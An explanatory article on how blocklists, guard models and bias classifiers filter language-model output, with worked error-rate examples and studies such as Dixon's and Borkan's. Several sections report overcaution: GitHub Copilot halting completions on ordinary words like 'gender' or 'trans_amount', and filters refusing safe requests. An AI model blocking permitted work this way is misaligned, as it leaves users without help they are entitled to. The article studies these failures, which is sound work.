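# Filters and fairness rules for language model output: how they work, what they wrongly block and what they miss

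## What are output filters and fairness constraints, and what are they meant to catch?

Large language models generate text from patterns in their training data, which contains insults, stereotypes and wording that treats one group of people as the norm, and the models repeat them. An output filter checks what a model has written before the user sees it. A fairness constraint is a rule about what the model may generate, either in a single text or in the proportions across many. For example, a rule might require that the chief executives in a hundred invented stories not all be men. Developers use both filters and constraints to keep gendered, stereotyped or exclusionary wording away from users.

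The simplest filter is a blocklist, which is triggered by listed words or patterns whatever the context. Other filters are models. A bias classifier, trained on labelled examples, scores a text, while a guard model labels it safe or unsafe under a list of harms. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems use separate guard models to check the user's input and the model's output, and each check requires an extra model run.

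Developers add these layers because they cost less than retraining, can be changed quickly and can be audited. A customer of Amazon's cloud service can edit a list of up to 10,000 blocked words and phrases in a web console, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Changing the model itself may mean collecting new data and training again. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) drew this contrast in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, where they called filters "relatively agile".

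### From prompt to reply

Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot to write a job advert for a nurse. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a working system that places a component named Guard between the user and the model. Guard receives the manager's request and passes it to the model, then receives the model's draft before the manager sees it.

Guard can act on the prompt, but this is a poor place to look for bias, because a request for a nurse advert is innocent and any bias appears in the reply ("she will bring a motherly touch to the ward"). Checking prompts also blocks many harmless requests. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) sent 1,250 hand-written prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 and compared the same filter in different positions. They counted a turn as useful if the user got a harmless and relevant answer.

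| Position of the filter | Useful turns | Turns that showed a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.8% | 1.3% |
| Reply only | 85.7% | 2.4% |
| Prompt and reply | 45.8% | 1.0% |

The team's explanation is that a modern model already declines or safely handles most harmful requests, so a filter on the prompt blocks many exchanges in which the reply would have been safe. The prompts concerned sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and the team deliberately included many harmful ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about bias or everyday use. The same reasoning probably applies to bias, perhaps more strongly, because a biased reply so often follows a harmless prompt.

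A layer can also act while the model is writing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software can adjust those probabilities before one is chosen. After "the ideal nurse knows that", for example, it might make "they" more likely relative to "she". *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), classes this as "intra-processing", which changes the model's behaviour in use without further training. Guard uses a cruder method when a reply streams onto the screen. It holds back each sentence until it is complete, checks it, and releases it if it passes. At the first failure it cuts the stream and sends a refusal. It cannot repair the reply, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences.

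When the reply doesn't need to appear as it is generated, Guard runs all its checks after the reply is finished. The user waits longer, but Guard can check the full text and still change any part of it.

A fairness constraint on proportions needs more than one reply to work on. In the definition that Gallegos and colleagues give for fairness between groups, someone picks a quantity M to measure and a tolerance ε, and requires for any two groups G and G′ that

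|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε.

M could be the share of reference letters that mention leadership. If a model mentions it in 55% of letters for men and 30% of letters for women, the 25-point gap breaks a rule with a tolerance of 10 points, even if no letter contains an objectionable word. The formula doesn't specify M, and Gallegos and colleagues call the choice subjective. Hao and colleagues describe how enforcement could work for image generators. A policy sets a minimum variety among the people pictured, and the model generates new images if the results fall short.

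### What a layer does on a match

Guardrails AI is the open-source toolkit on which the PLLuM team built Guard. Its *OnFail Actions* documentation shows how each option for handling a failed check treats the same rude reply, "damn you!". Blocking returns an empty response. An automatic fix deletes the offending word and returns "you!", which passes the filter but is useless as a reply. Regeneration sends the model an error message listing the forbidden words and requests another attempt. The mildest option logs the failure and returns the reply unchanged.

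Masking replaces the matched text with a placeholder. Amazon's service offers it only for personal data, with tags such as {NAME}, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The same page recommends first using "detect mode", which only flags matches, so that the developer can collect the filter's mistakes on real traffic before letting it block anything.

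The action taken on flagged text matters a great deal for harmless replies, but hardly at all for harmful replies that the filter misses. When Hu and colleagues rewrote each flagged reply once and checked it again instead of blocking it immediately, blocked turns fell from 9.6% to 0.24% and useful turns rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. The number of harmful replies shown stayed at 30 because the filter had never flagged them. Rewriting also removed crisis support information from some replies on subjects close to self-harm.

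Training changes the model, but none of these actions does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data curation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers) under the development of safer models, and content filters under monitoring and control. Developers also filter training data, so the word "filter" can refer to either stage. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits both kinds, including a blocklist that removes any training text containing a listed sexual term. Such a list affects what a model learns, while an output filter determines what one user sees on one occasion. A user who meets a refusal usually cannot tell whether the model or the filter produced it.

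### What the layers are meant to catch

A slur is a word or phrase that by itself denigrates a social group, as in "That whore got the promotion." A toxic remark attacks or threatens a group, or incites hatred of it, and can do so without a slur, as in "I hate Latinos." Both contain openly hostile wording that a filter can look for.

An open stereotype states a generalisation outright, such as "Women are naturally bad at driving", an example from Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*. A subtle stereotype is conveyed through implication, praise, omission or the roles people are given: "Maria kept the office cheerful while David set the strategy." This sentence makes no claim about women or men in general and might be a true report about two colleagues. Readers see a stereotype in it only because they know the old pattern of giving women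 supporting roles and men leading ones. Cignarella and colleagues distinguish stereotypes from hate speech because stereotypes can be implicit and normalised, with no aggressive language.

Exclusionary wording treats one group as the norm or leaves others out, as in "Every chairman must bring his own notes." Gallegos and colleagues cite the phrase "both genders", which omits non-binary people, and the machine translation of "I am happy" into French as "je suis heureux", which is masculine although the English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. They add that switching to the feminine may be no better, because it can also assume a gender the context doesn't specify.

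These categories overlap, and sources define them differently, which affects what a filter catches. Gallegos and colleagues define a stereotype as a *negative* abstraction about a group. Cignarella and colleagues include any fixed trait that people ascribe to someone because of group membership, so their examples include "Asian people are good at math" and "People with disabilities are always inspirational". A filter that follows the narrower definition will pass both sentences, which is correct under that definition. Commercial categories tend to focus on hostility. The "hate" category in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* covers text that discriminates against, criticises, insults, denounces or dehumanises people for their identity. It does not clearly cover "Every chairman must bring his own notes" or the Maria and David example.

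### Two kinds of error

Take a blocklist of three words, "bitch", "queer" and "whore", and give it three sentences.

| Sentence | Listed word | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library runs a queer book club on Thursdays." | queer | Blocked | Wrong: the sentence is harmless |
| "Girls are not good at math." | none | Passed | Wrong: the sentence is an open stereotype |
| "That whore got the promotion." | whore | Blocked | Right |

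The book club example is a false positive, meaning that the filter flags harmless text. The sentence about girls, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses to illustrate stereotyping, is a false negative, meaning that the filter passes biased text. Adding "girls" to the list would catch that sentence, but it would also block harmless text such as a girls' football team's fixture list.

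To say how often a filter errs, someone has to label a set of texts by hand and compare the labels with the filter's decisions. Here are 100 invented texts and an invented filter:

| | Biased | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Passed | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The false-negative rate is the share of biased texts that it passes, 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, 15 of 25, or 60%. The PLLuM team's detector for verbal aggression performed similarly, with a precision of 64%, and missed 32% of the aggressive texts in its test set.

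Precision depends heavily on how common biased text is. Suppose the same filter, with the same two error rates, is applied to 1,000 texts of which only 20 are biased. It still catches 15, but it now flags about 123 of the 980 harmless ones, and precision drops to 11%. An experiment by Hu and colleagues had a similar result. Human annotators judged 46 of the 1,250 original replies harmful. The filter flagged 120 replies, of which 16 were among the 46. Its false-positive rate was under 9%, which would have looked respectable if reported alone, but its precision was 13% and its false-negative rate 65%.

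Published false-positive rates don't all use the same denominator. Hu and colleagues report an "end-to-end" rate that divides the number of safe prompts ending in a block by all turns, including harmful ones, so it differs from the rate defined above. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary rate but computes it separately for each identity group, then divides it by the rate for the whole dataset. A result above 1 means that the filter wrongly flags harmless text about that group more often than harmless text in general.

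Many filters give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. Suppose the invented filter scores texts from 0 to 1 and the table shows its flags at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce its flags to 3 harmless texts and 9 biased ones. The false-positive rate would fall to about 4% and precision would rise to 75%, but the false-negative rate would rise from 25% to 55%. Product settings can make it unclear whether the threshold is going up or down. On Amazon's service, a "high" filter strength means a low threshold, so the filter blocks even matches in which it has low confidence.

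Adding a filter to a language model can reduce harmful answers but also make it refuse more safe requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put an input filter in front of a small language model and tested it on dangerous requests rather than on bias. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while the share of safe prompts refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%.

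All of these figures depend on how the column headings are defined. If the 100 texts include "Asian people are good at math" and the filter flags it, the flag is a false positive under Gallegos and colleagues' definition but a correct catch under Cignarella and colleagues'. The filter's measured precision therefore changes with the definition, even though it flags the same texts.

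## How do word blocklists work, and why do they block harmless text?

A blocklist checks whether a text contains certain strings of letters, as an easier substitute for judging whether the text is biased. The check takes almost no computing time, needs no second model and leaves a record of which entry caused a block. But it also blocks harmless text, because a listed string can appear inside a longer, harmless word or as a word in a harmless sentence. Careful programming can reduce the first kind of error, but it can do little about the second.

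### How the software finds a match

The software usually converts the text to lower case first, so that one entry covers "Whore", "whore" and "WHORE". It may also strip accents. In an example from *gofuckyourself* (boosh, 2021), a small swear filter for the Go programming language, "fûçking" matches the entry "fuck". These changes also remove useful information, such as the capital letter that helps distinguish the name "Dick" from the vulgar insult.

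The software then compares the text with the list by whole word, substring or pattern. Whole-word matching splits the text at spaces and punctuation and compares each piece with the list. Substring matching searches for each entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. A pattern is a compromise that might require the entry to begin a word but allow exceptions. The table applies each method to the entry "homo", with exceptions in the pattern for "homogen-" and "Homo sapiens".

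| Text | Substring | Whole word | Pattern with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a homogenous group" | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| "Homo sapiens" | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| "a list of homonyms" | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| "get rid of the homos" | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |

Substring matching catches the hostile phrase but also blocks all three harmless ones. Whole-word matching misses the hostile phrase, because the plural differs from the entry, and still blocks "Homo sapiens". The pattern gets three of the four right but blocks "homonyms" until someone adds another exception, and "homoeopathy" would need one too. The Go filter accepts the pattern "^ass", which matches only at the start of a word, so it allows "classic" but still blocks "assistance". IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, uses that word to warn about filters that print "***istance". Programmers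 call this type of error the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

An English blocklist does worse on other languages. In *Detected racial slurs inside legit words*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a content warning on a Hungarian text. The user deleted characters one at a time and traced the warning to "kikerülhet", a form of a verb meaning "to avoid", whose first four letters spell an English slur for Jews. Because the slur is at the start of the word, only whole-word matching would have avoided the warning. This is one undated report about a prompt, not a model's reply, and the user only inferred that a blocklist caused the warning. A classifier that reads words in fragments could have given the same result. Whole-word matching can also block harmless words in other languages, such as "dick", an everyday German adjective meaning "thick".

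No matching method can prevent the wrong block on the library's queer book club, because the text does contain the listed word "queer". The list's owner can delete the entry, which also lets the word through as an insult, or keep it and accept the wrong blocks. Some entries can be deleted with little loss. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) edited a public list of bad words before using it on training data, so that it would not remove mentions of people as "asian" or "canadian".

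### Lists that moved on to other jobs

Darius Kazemi, who built Twitter bots, released a filter called WordFilter in 2013. His bots assembled sentences from found text or random dictionary words, and he didn't want them to post anything he wouldn't say himself. Kazemi (2013) explained in *New npm package for bot-makers* that the list covers racist, sexist and ableist words but leaves out "shit" and "fuck", which he didn't object to. He chose substring matching because people keep coining insults by joining words together, and he couldn't keep up with them. He accepted that the filter would also block "homogenous" and "Pakistan" in order to avoid false negatives.

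This trade-off is sensible for a joke bot. If the filter rejects a post about Pakistan, the bot can write a different one and nothing is lost. But if a student asks a chatbot about the history of Pakistan, the chatbot can't substitute a reply about something else.

A blocklist that blocks harmless words can still miss offensive sentences. WordFilter catches compounds such as "bitchslap" but also blocks "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe". Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, points out that it still passes any sentence of the form "all [ethnicity] are [vulgarity]". Kazemi had a related problem with a bot that swapped names between newspaper headlines. Every word came from a newspaper, yet putting Bruce Willis into a headline about a woman's red-carpet dress could read as a joke about transgender people. He therefore forbade swaps between men and women, which a list of banned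 words couldn't do because the rule applies to combinations.

Longer blocklists also include words that are offensive only in combination with others. Veale describes a 2016 Coca-Cola campaign that invited people to caption animated images. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the campaign's filter and found that it blocked "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". These words could be used in an attack on the company or an ethnic insult, but they are harmless in nearly every sentence.

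The most consequential reuse of a blocklist involves one that Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, wrote for its search suggestions and recommendations. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* describes its contents as subjective and gives the test used to choose them: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test does little harm in a search box, since users can still type a word that the box doesn't suggest. The creators of C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, applied the list much more harshly, discarding every web page that contained any word on it.

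Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used software to sort 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages with words for sexual orientation than pages with words for race or ethnicity. The team read 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

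The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned these labels, so some pages may be mislabelled, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Long pages suffered most. From the counts that Dodge and colleagues give, the list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, or about 8%, but it cut the text from 198 billion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion, or 21%. The average discarded page therefore had about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for a page that stayed. Chance alone would produce a gap in this direction. Suppose a listed word turns up harmlessly once in every 10,000 words, independently of the words around it. The probability that a text of n words contains at least one is then

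1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

which is 1% for a reply of 100 words and 18% for a report of 2,000. A chatbot that blocks a whole reply for one listed word will block long answers more often than short ones, even if the long answers are no ruder.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the Shutterstock list on web pages from August 2024, removing single sentences instead of whole pages, and counted how many mentions of named people were lost. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Its focus on sexual words probably explains part of the difference. The most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and across the lists and classifiers in the study, the Western women who lost the most mentions were pornographic actors. A second list, drawn from the hate-speech database Hatebase, removed less than 1% of mentions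 in every group. Its most common matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", and removing sentences for containing "married to" has no obvious benefit.

These results concern training data, but output filters match words in the same way, and few operators publish what their lists have blocked.

### GitHub Copilot's hidden list

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a coded list of 1,170 words in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as a developer types. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stopped Copilot from responding to input or generating output that contained offensive terms. It also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called this "not a very sophisticated" approach and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment rather than protect users.

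GitHub stored the blocked words in the software as hashes, which are codes that can't be directly read back as words. The software hashes each word it processes and checks whether the result is on the list. An outsider can still recover entries by hashing guesses until one matches.

Hashing a blocklist also affects which harmless text it blocks. The hashes of "trans" and "transaction" are unrelated, so a hashed list suits whole-word matching and largely avoids the Scunthorpe problem. It can still block a variable name like "trans_amount", in which a programmer has shortened "transaction" to "trans". If the software splits names at the underscore, "trans" becomes a whole word and matches the list.

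That would explain one of the complaints from users. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, developers report that suggestions stop in files containing "gender" or "sex". One of them works in fashion, where age and gender are basic data categories. A thread from early 2025, *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, adds the claim about "trans_". A participant who works in school technology says that Copilot will fill in "HomePhone" but not "Gender". Another says that while typing "assert", a common programming command, suggestions stop at "ass" and resume with the next letter, which is how whole-word matching would treat a half-typed word.

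*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes the most careful of these informal tests. A developer working in R, a language for statistics, made a table of facts about Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write one short function per column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. It stalled at "immigrant" and "transgender" in the description, the function's name and the line that selects the column. To check whether these topics were just rarer in the training data, the developer added a column for the percentage of data scientists, which no Canadian census asks about. Copilot completed that function without trouble. This suggests that Copilot was reacting to the words themselves, though the cause could be a blocklist or some other check.

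Some other users in the 2025 thread had no trouble. One analysed census data with columns for transgender and homosexual people, and another asked Copilot's chat window to sort contacts by gender, which it did. A third tried automatic completion on a script about gender, found that it failed, and suggested that chat and completion behave differently.

GitHub's published descriptions of Copilot's filters could describe either a word list or a classifier. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva explains that Copilot checks each response for toxic language and cuts short or discards one that fails, which would look to the user like no response. GitHub's *Application card*, as it stood in July 2026, refers to content filters that block harmful, offensive or insecure suggestions. GitHub's FAQ says filters help Copilot "avoid synthesizing suggestions in sensitive contexts". The latest user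 reports date from early 2025, so it is unclear whether "gender" still stops a completion.

Google made a comparable choice when it barred gendered pronouns from Gmail's automatic suggestions. In both products, a missing suggestion means a few more seconds of typing, so a crude list is easier to defend than it would be in a chatbot. The missing suggestions affect some users more than others. One comment repeated in the 2025 thread came from someone at a hospital that was trying to reconcile how its old and new systems record sex and gender identity, so that doctors could use the right names for their patients.

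### Replacing gendered words

A blocklist can pair each entry with a substitute, so that the user receives a usable sentence instead of a refusal. This suits exclusionary language, where the offending word usually has a neutral equivalent, such as "chair" for "chairman" or "firefighter" for "fireman". But a wrong replacement can be harder to notice than a wrong block.

Substring replacement gives the silliest results. It turned "classic" into "clbuttic" on enough websites to become a programmers' joke, and a rule that changed "man" to "person" would turn Germany into "Gerpersony". Atwood, in *Obscenity Filters*, calls replacing words in human writing "fraught with peril" and doubts that code alone can ever solve the problem. Whole-word replacement avoids these absurdities and makes quieter mistakes. Here are three invented rules, "chairman" to "chair", "mankind" to "humanity" and "master"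 to "main", applied to harmless text:

| Original | After replacement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Chairman Mao died in 1976." | "Chair Mao died in 1976." | A historical title |
| Armstrong said "one giant leap for mankind". | Armstrong said "one giant leap for humanity". | A misquotation |
| "She has a master's degree." | "She has a main's degree." | A technical term, split at the apostrophe |
| "Many firms now write 'chair' for 'chairman'." | "Many firms now write 'chair' for 'chair'." | A sentence about the word itself |

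Exceptions for text in quotation marks and for capitalised titles before names can prevent some of these errors. But the filter would then also pass text in which a model has an invented manager say "a job for a real man". That would be an error if the user wanted a recruitment brochure, but not if they wanted a satirical story.

Writing assistants such as Microsoft Editor and Google Docs have suggested more inclusive wording, but they let the writer decide. A historian can ignore a suggestion to change "Chairman Mao". The same word list does more damage in an output filter that rewrites a reply before anyone reads it, because nobody can reject a bad change.

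Some lists contain words that don't state anyone's gender but are associated with one. Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay compiled two such lists for a 2011 study of job advertisements. Their masculine words include "competitive", "dominant" and "leader", and their feminine words include "support", "understand" and "interpersonal". They found more masculine words in advertisements for male-dominated occupations. In experiments, women found jobs less appealing when the advertisements used more masculine wording.

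The effect comes from an advert's wording as a whole, so these words are poor triggers for a filter. "Leader" is not biased in itself, and deleting it from an advert for a team leader would misdescribe the job. Counting the words across the advert is closer to what the study measured, but it has all the usual problems of matching. Many entries are stems, such as "lead-" and "analy-", which each match several forms of a word. An advert for a hospital chemist who will "analyse drinking water for lead" would be counted as having two masculine words, even though "lead" here means the metal.

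### When a filter relies on slurs

Streamers on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, can use a tool called AutoMod to hold back unwanted chat messages. AutoMod uses machine learning, so it is not a plain blocklist, but an audit found that, like a blocklist, it blocks harmless messages and lets hateful ones through. In that audit, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) opened streams that only they could see and used bots to send more than 107,000 messages from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum. The audit tested chat messages, not a language model's output, so its error rates don't transfer directly to chatbots.

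| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, synthetic, mostly implied hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real comments | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its flags did not help distinguish them. About 73% of the harmless messages it flagged contained profanity, while 89.8% of the hateful messages it missed contained none.

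To test whether AutoMod's decisions depended on slurs, the team took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had passed and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110, although the messages had already been hateful and their argument had not changed.

The team then picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, of the kind someone might use to teach or encourage. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The team built each sentence around a phrase likely to be flagged, so these figures describe the hardest cases. The 16% in the table is a better guide to harmless messages in general, though DynaHate's deliberately difficult examples inflate that number too.

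Some messages disappeared before AutoMod could process them. Most contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide blocklist, working alongside the model, removed them. The suspected list removed 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender but only 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. People often express contempt for women without using slurs, so a list of slurs catches little of it.

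Software that considers the whole sentence can catch many of the hateful messages that AutoMod misses. The team gave seven openly available language models Twitch's community guidelines and asked them to judge a set of messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24%, with lower precision than any of the models.

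## How do classifiers and language-model judges decide that a text is biased?

Software that considers a whole sentence still needs a standard for calling it biased. A bias classifier learns its standard from thousands of texts that people have labeled, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match those labels. A guard model or language-model judge takes at least part of its standard from a written policy supplied with the text. Unbalanced examples can teach a classifier to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse. A policy can fail by leaving out stereotypes or by not covering text that quotes a prejudice in order to reject it.

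### From labelled comments to a score

Much of the early research on this problem concerned online comments, before developers began filtering chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion, and non-toxic otherwise. That definition concerns hostility, so the classifier could correctly give a politely worded stereotype a low toxicity score.

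The simplest classifier of this kind is a logistic model. Training gives each word a weight, and the model adds the weights of the words in a text to a constant b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. A second formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Take an invented model in which b is −2.5, "gay" has a weight of 1.8, "idiot" has a weight of 3.2 and every other word has a weight of zero. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these results:

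| Text | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man." | −0.7 | 0.33 | Passed |
| "You are an idiot." | 0.7 | 0.67 | Flagged |
| "My gay brother felt like an idiot when he missed his train." | 2.5 | 0.92 | Flagged |
| "Women can't be trusted with money." | −2.5 | 0.08 | Passed |

The story about the missed train gets the highest score and the open stereotype gets the lowest. Unlike a blocklist, the model can weigh several words together, and "gay" alone doesn't trigger a flag. But it has no information about who is calling whom an idiot.

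### Why "gay" gains a positive weight

In the comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic ones but only 0.5% of all comments. Suppose that 9.6% of the comments were toxic, which was the share in their test set. Every 100,000 comments would then divide like this:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 |
| Doesn't contain "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 |
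| Total | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 |

A logistic model that considers only this word fits the data best when its score for each row equals the share of toxic comments in that row. This is 57.6% for comments with "gay" and 9.4% for the rest. Working backwards through the formula gives the constant and the weight:

b = ln(9,312 / 90,188) = −2.27

b + w = ln(288 / 212) = 0.31

w = 0.31 + 2.27 = 2.58.

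The model gives "I am a gay man" a score of 0.58 and flags it at a threshold of 0.5, even though nothing in it is hostile.

A model that takes more words into account can put some of this weight on insults. If every abusive comment containing "gay" also contained a word like "idiot", and no harmless comment did, the insults could explain the labels and "gay" would need little weight. But a comment such as "that's so gay" contains no other obvious sign of abuse. Training raises the weight of "gay" to give such comments high scores, which also raises the scores of harmless comments containing the word.

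The word "gay" does correlate with abuse in this data, because people use it as an insult and attack gay people. The classifier errs when it counts the word against a sentence that does neither. The weight it gives the word may suit chatbot replies even less than comments, since a chatbot probably mentions gay people far more often in neutral answers than in insults.

Larger classifiers represent words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. A neural network can then use word order and context. Dixon and colleagues used one and still found unreasonably high scores for sentences like "I am a gay man". Their explanation is that the network could have learned to use the context, but the training data contained too few harmless examples to penalise it for relying on the word "gay".

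The problem persisted in later networks. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. According to earlier research described in *SS-BERT* (2021), classifiers built from BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, also gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

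### Adding harmless examples

If the cause is a shortage of harmless examples, adding some should help. For this, Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. They assumed that text from a published article would be harmless, so they did not label every passage. They checked 1,000 of them, and 99.5% were harmless.

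They added enough harmless text containing each term to bring its share of toxic examples down to the dataset average. By the arithmetic above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 additions, so it probably accounted for most of the new material. The team also balanced the examples by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and a network trained only on long harmless passages about gay people might still have flagged short harmless ones.

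To test the result, the team wrote sentence templates and inserted identity terms from a list of 51. Harmless templates included "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones included "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the same sentences appear with every term, a difference in error rates between "gay" and "Canadian" must come from how the classifier treats those words.

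The team summed these differences. FPR is the false-positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing the term t:

false-positive gap = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

A sum of zero means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often for every term. The classifier could still be inaccurate, for example by wrongly flagging half of them for every term. The team calculated the same sum for false-negative rates and compared three versions of the classifier, training each one ten times.

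| Training data | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With 4,620 passages chosen for identity terms | 52.94 | 30.73 |

With 51 terms, a single classifier can't have a total gap above 51, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average false-positive gap fell from about 15 percentage points per term to about 10. The random passages didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the extra text. The classifier's performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

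The remedy removed less than a third of the false-positive gap. It also requires someone to list the affected words in advance, a limitation Dixon and colleagues acknowledged. They expected words like "black" and "white", which have many uses besides naming groups, to be especially difficult.

Another approach changes how much each existing example counts. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) weighted training examples so that identity terms would no longer predict the label. In the table of 100,000 comments, a simple version would count each of the 212 harmless comments containing "gay" about 13 times. The paper's method needs a list of identity terms but no new text. Its drawback is that a small set of comments contains a limited range of harmless ways to mention gay people, and repeating them doesn't add more.

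### Measuring errors without choosing a threshold

Dixon and colleagues had to choose a threshold before they could count errors, and a different threshold would have given different gaps. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a threshold by testing how a classifier ranks texts. It starts from a standard measure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

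They calculated three versions for each group, with "other texts" meaning those that don't mention the group:

| Measure | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier can't separate toxic from harmless text about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Other texts | About the group | Harmless text about the group scores too high, which leads to false positives |
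| BNSP AUC | About the group | Other texts | Toxic text about the group scores too low, which leads to false negatives |

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers to websites. Jigsaw had trained the later version with added harmless examples, following Dixon and colleagues' method. On the template sentences, the original version's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not. In the later version, the figure for "homosexual" rose to 0.91, and the figure for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

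The subgroup AUC for both words was already 0.98 in the original version. Perspective almost always scored toxic sentences about gay people higher than harmless ones, but it scored both too high. A website that applied one threshold to every comment would therefore block many harmless comments about gay people.

A further measure compares harmless texts only with each other, and it gives a less favourable picture of the remedy. It equals

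½ − P(a harmless text about others scores higher than a harmless text about the group).

Zero is ideal, and 0.5 means that harmless text about the group always scores higher than other harmless text. For "gay", the measure moved only from 0.48 to 0.47. The added examples had lowered the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" enough to put them below most toxic sentences, but in the later version, such a sentence still outscored a harmless sentence without the word about 97% of the time.

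Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues also released a collection of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters judged each one on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic". For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which groups the comment mentioned, and so caught phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms can miss. Raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but about 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning homosexuality.

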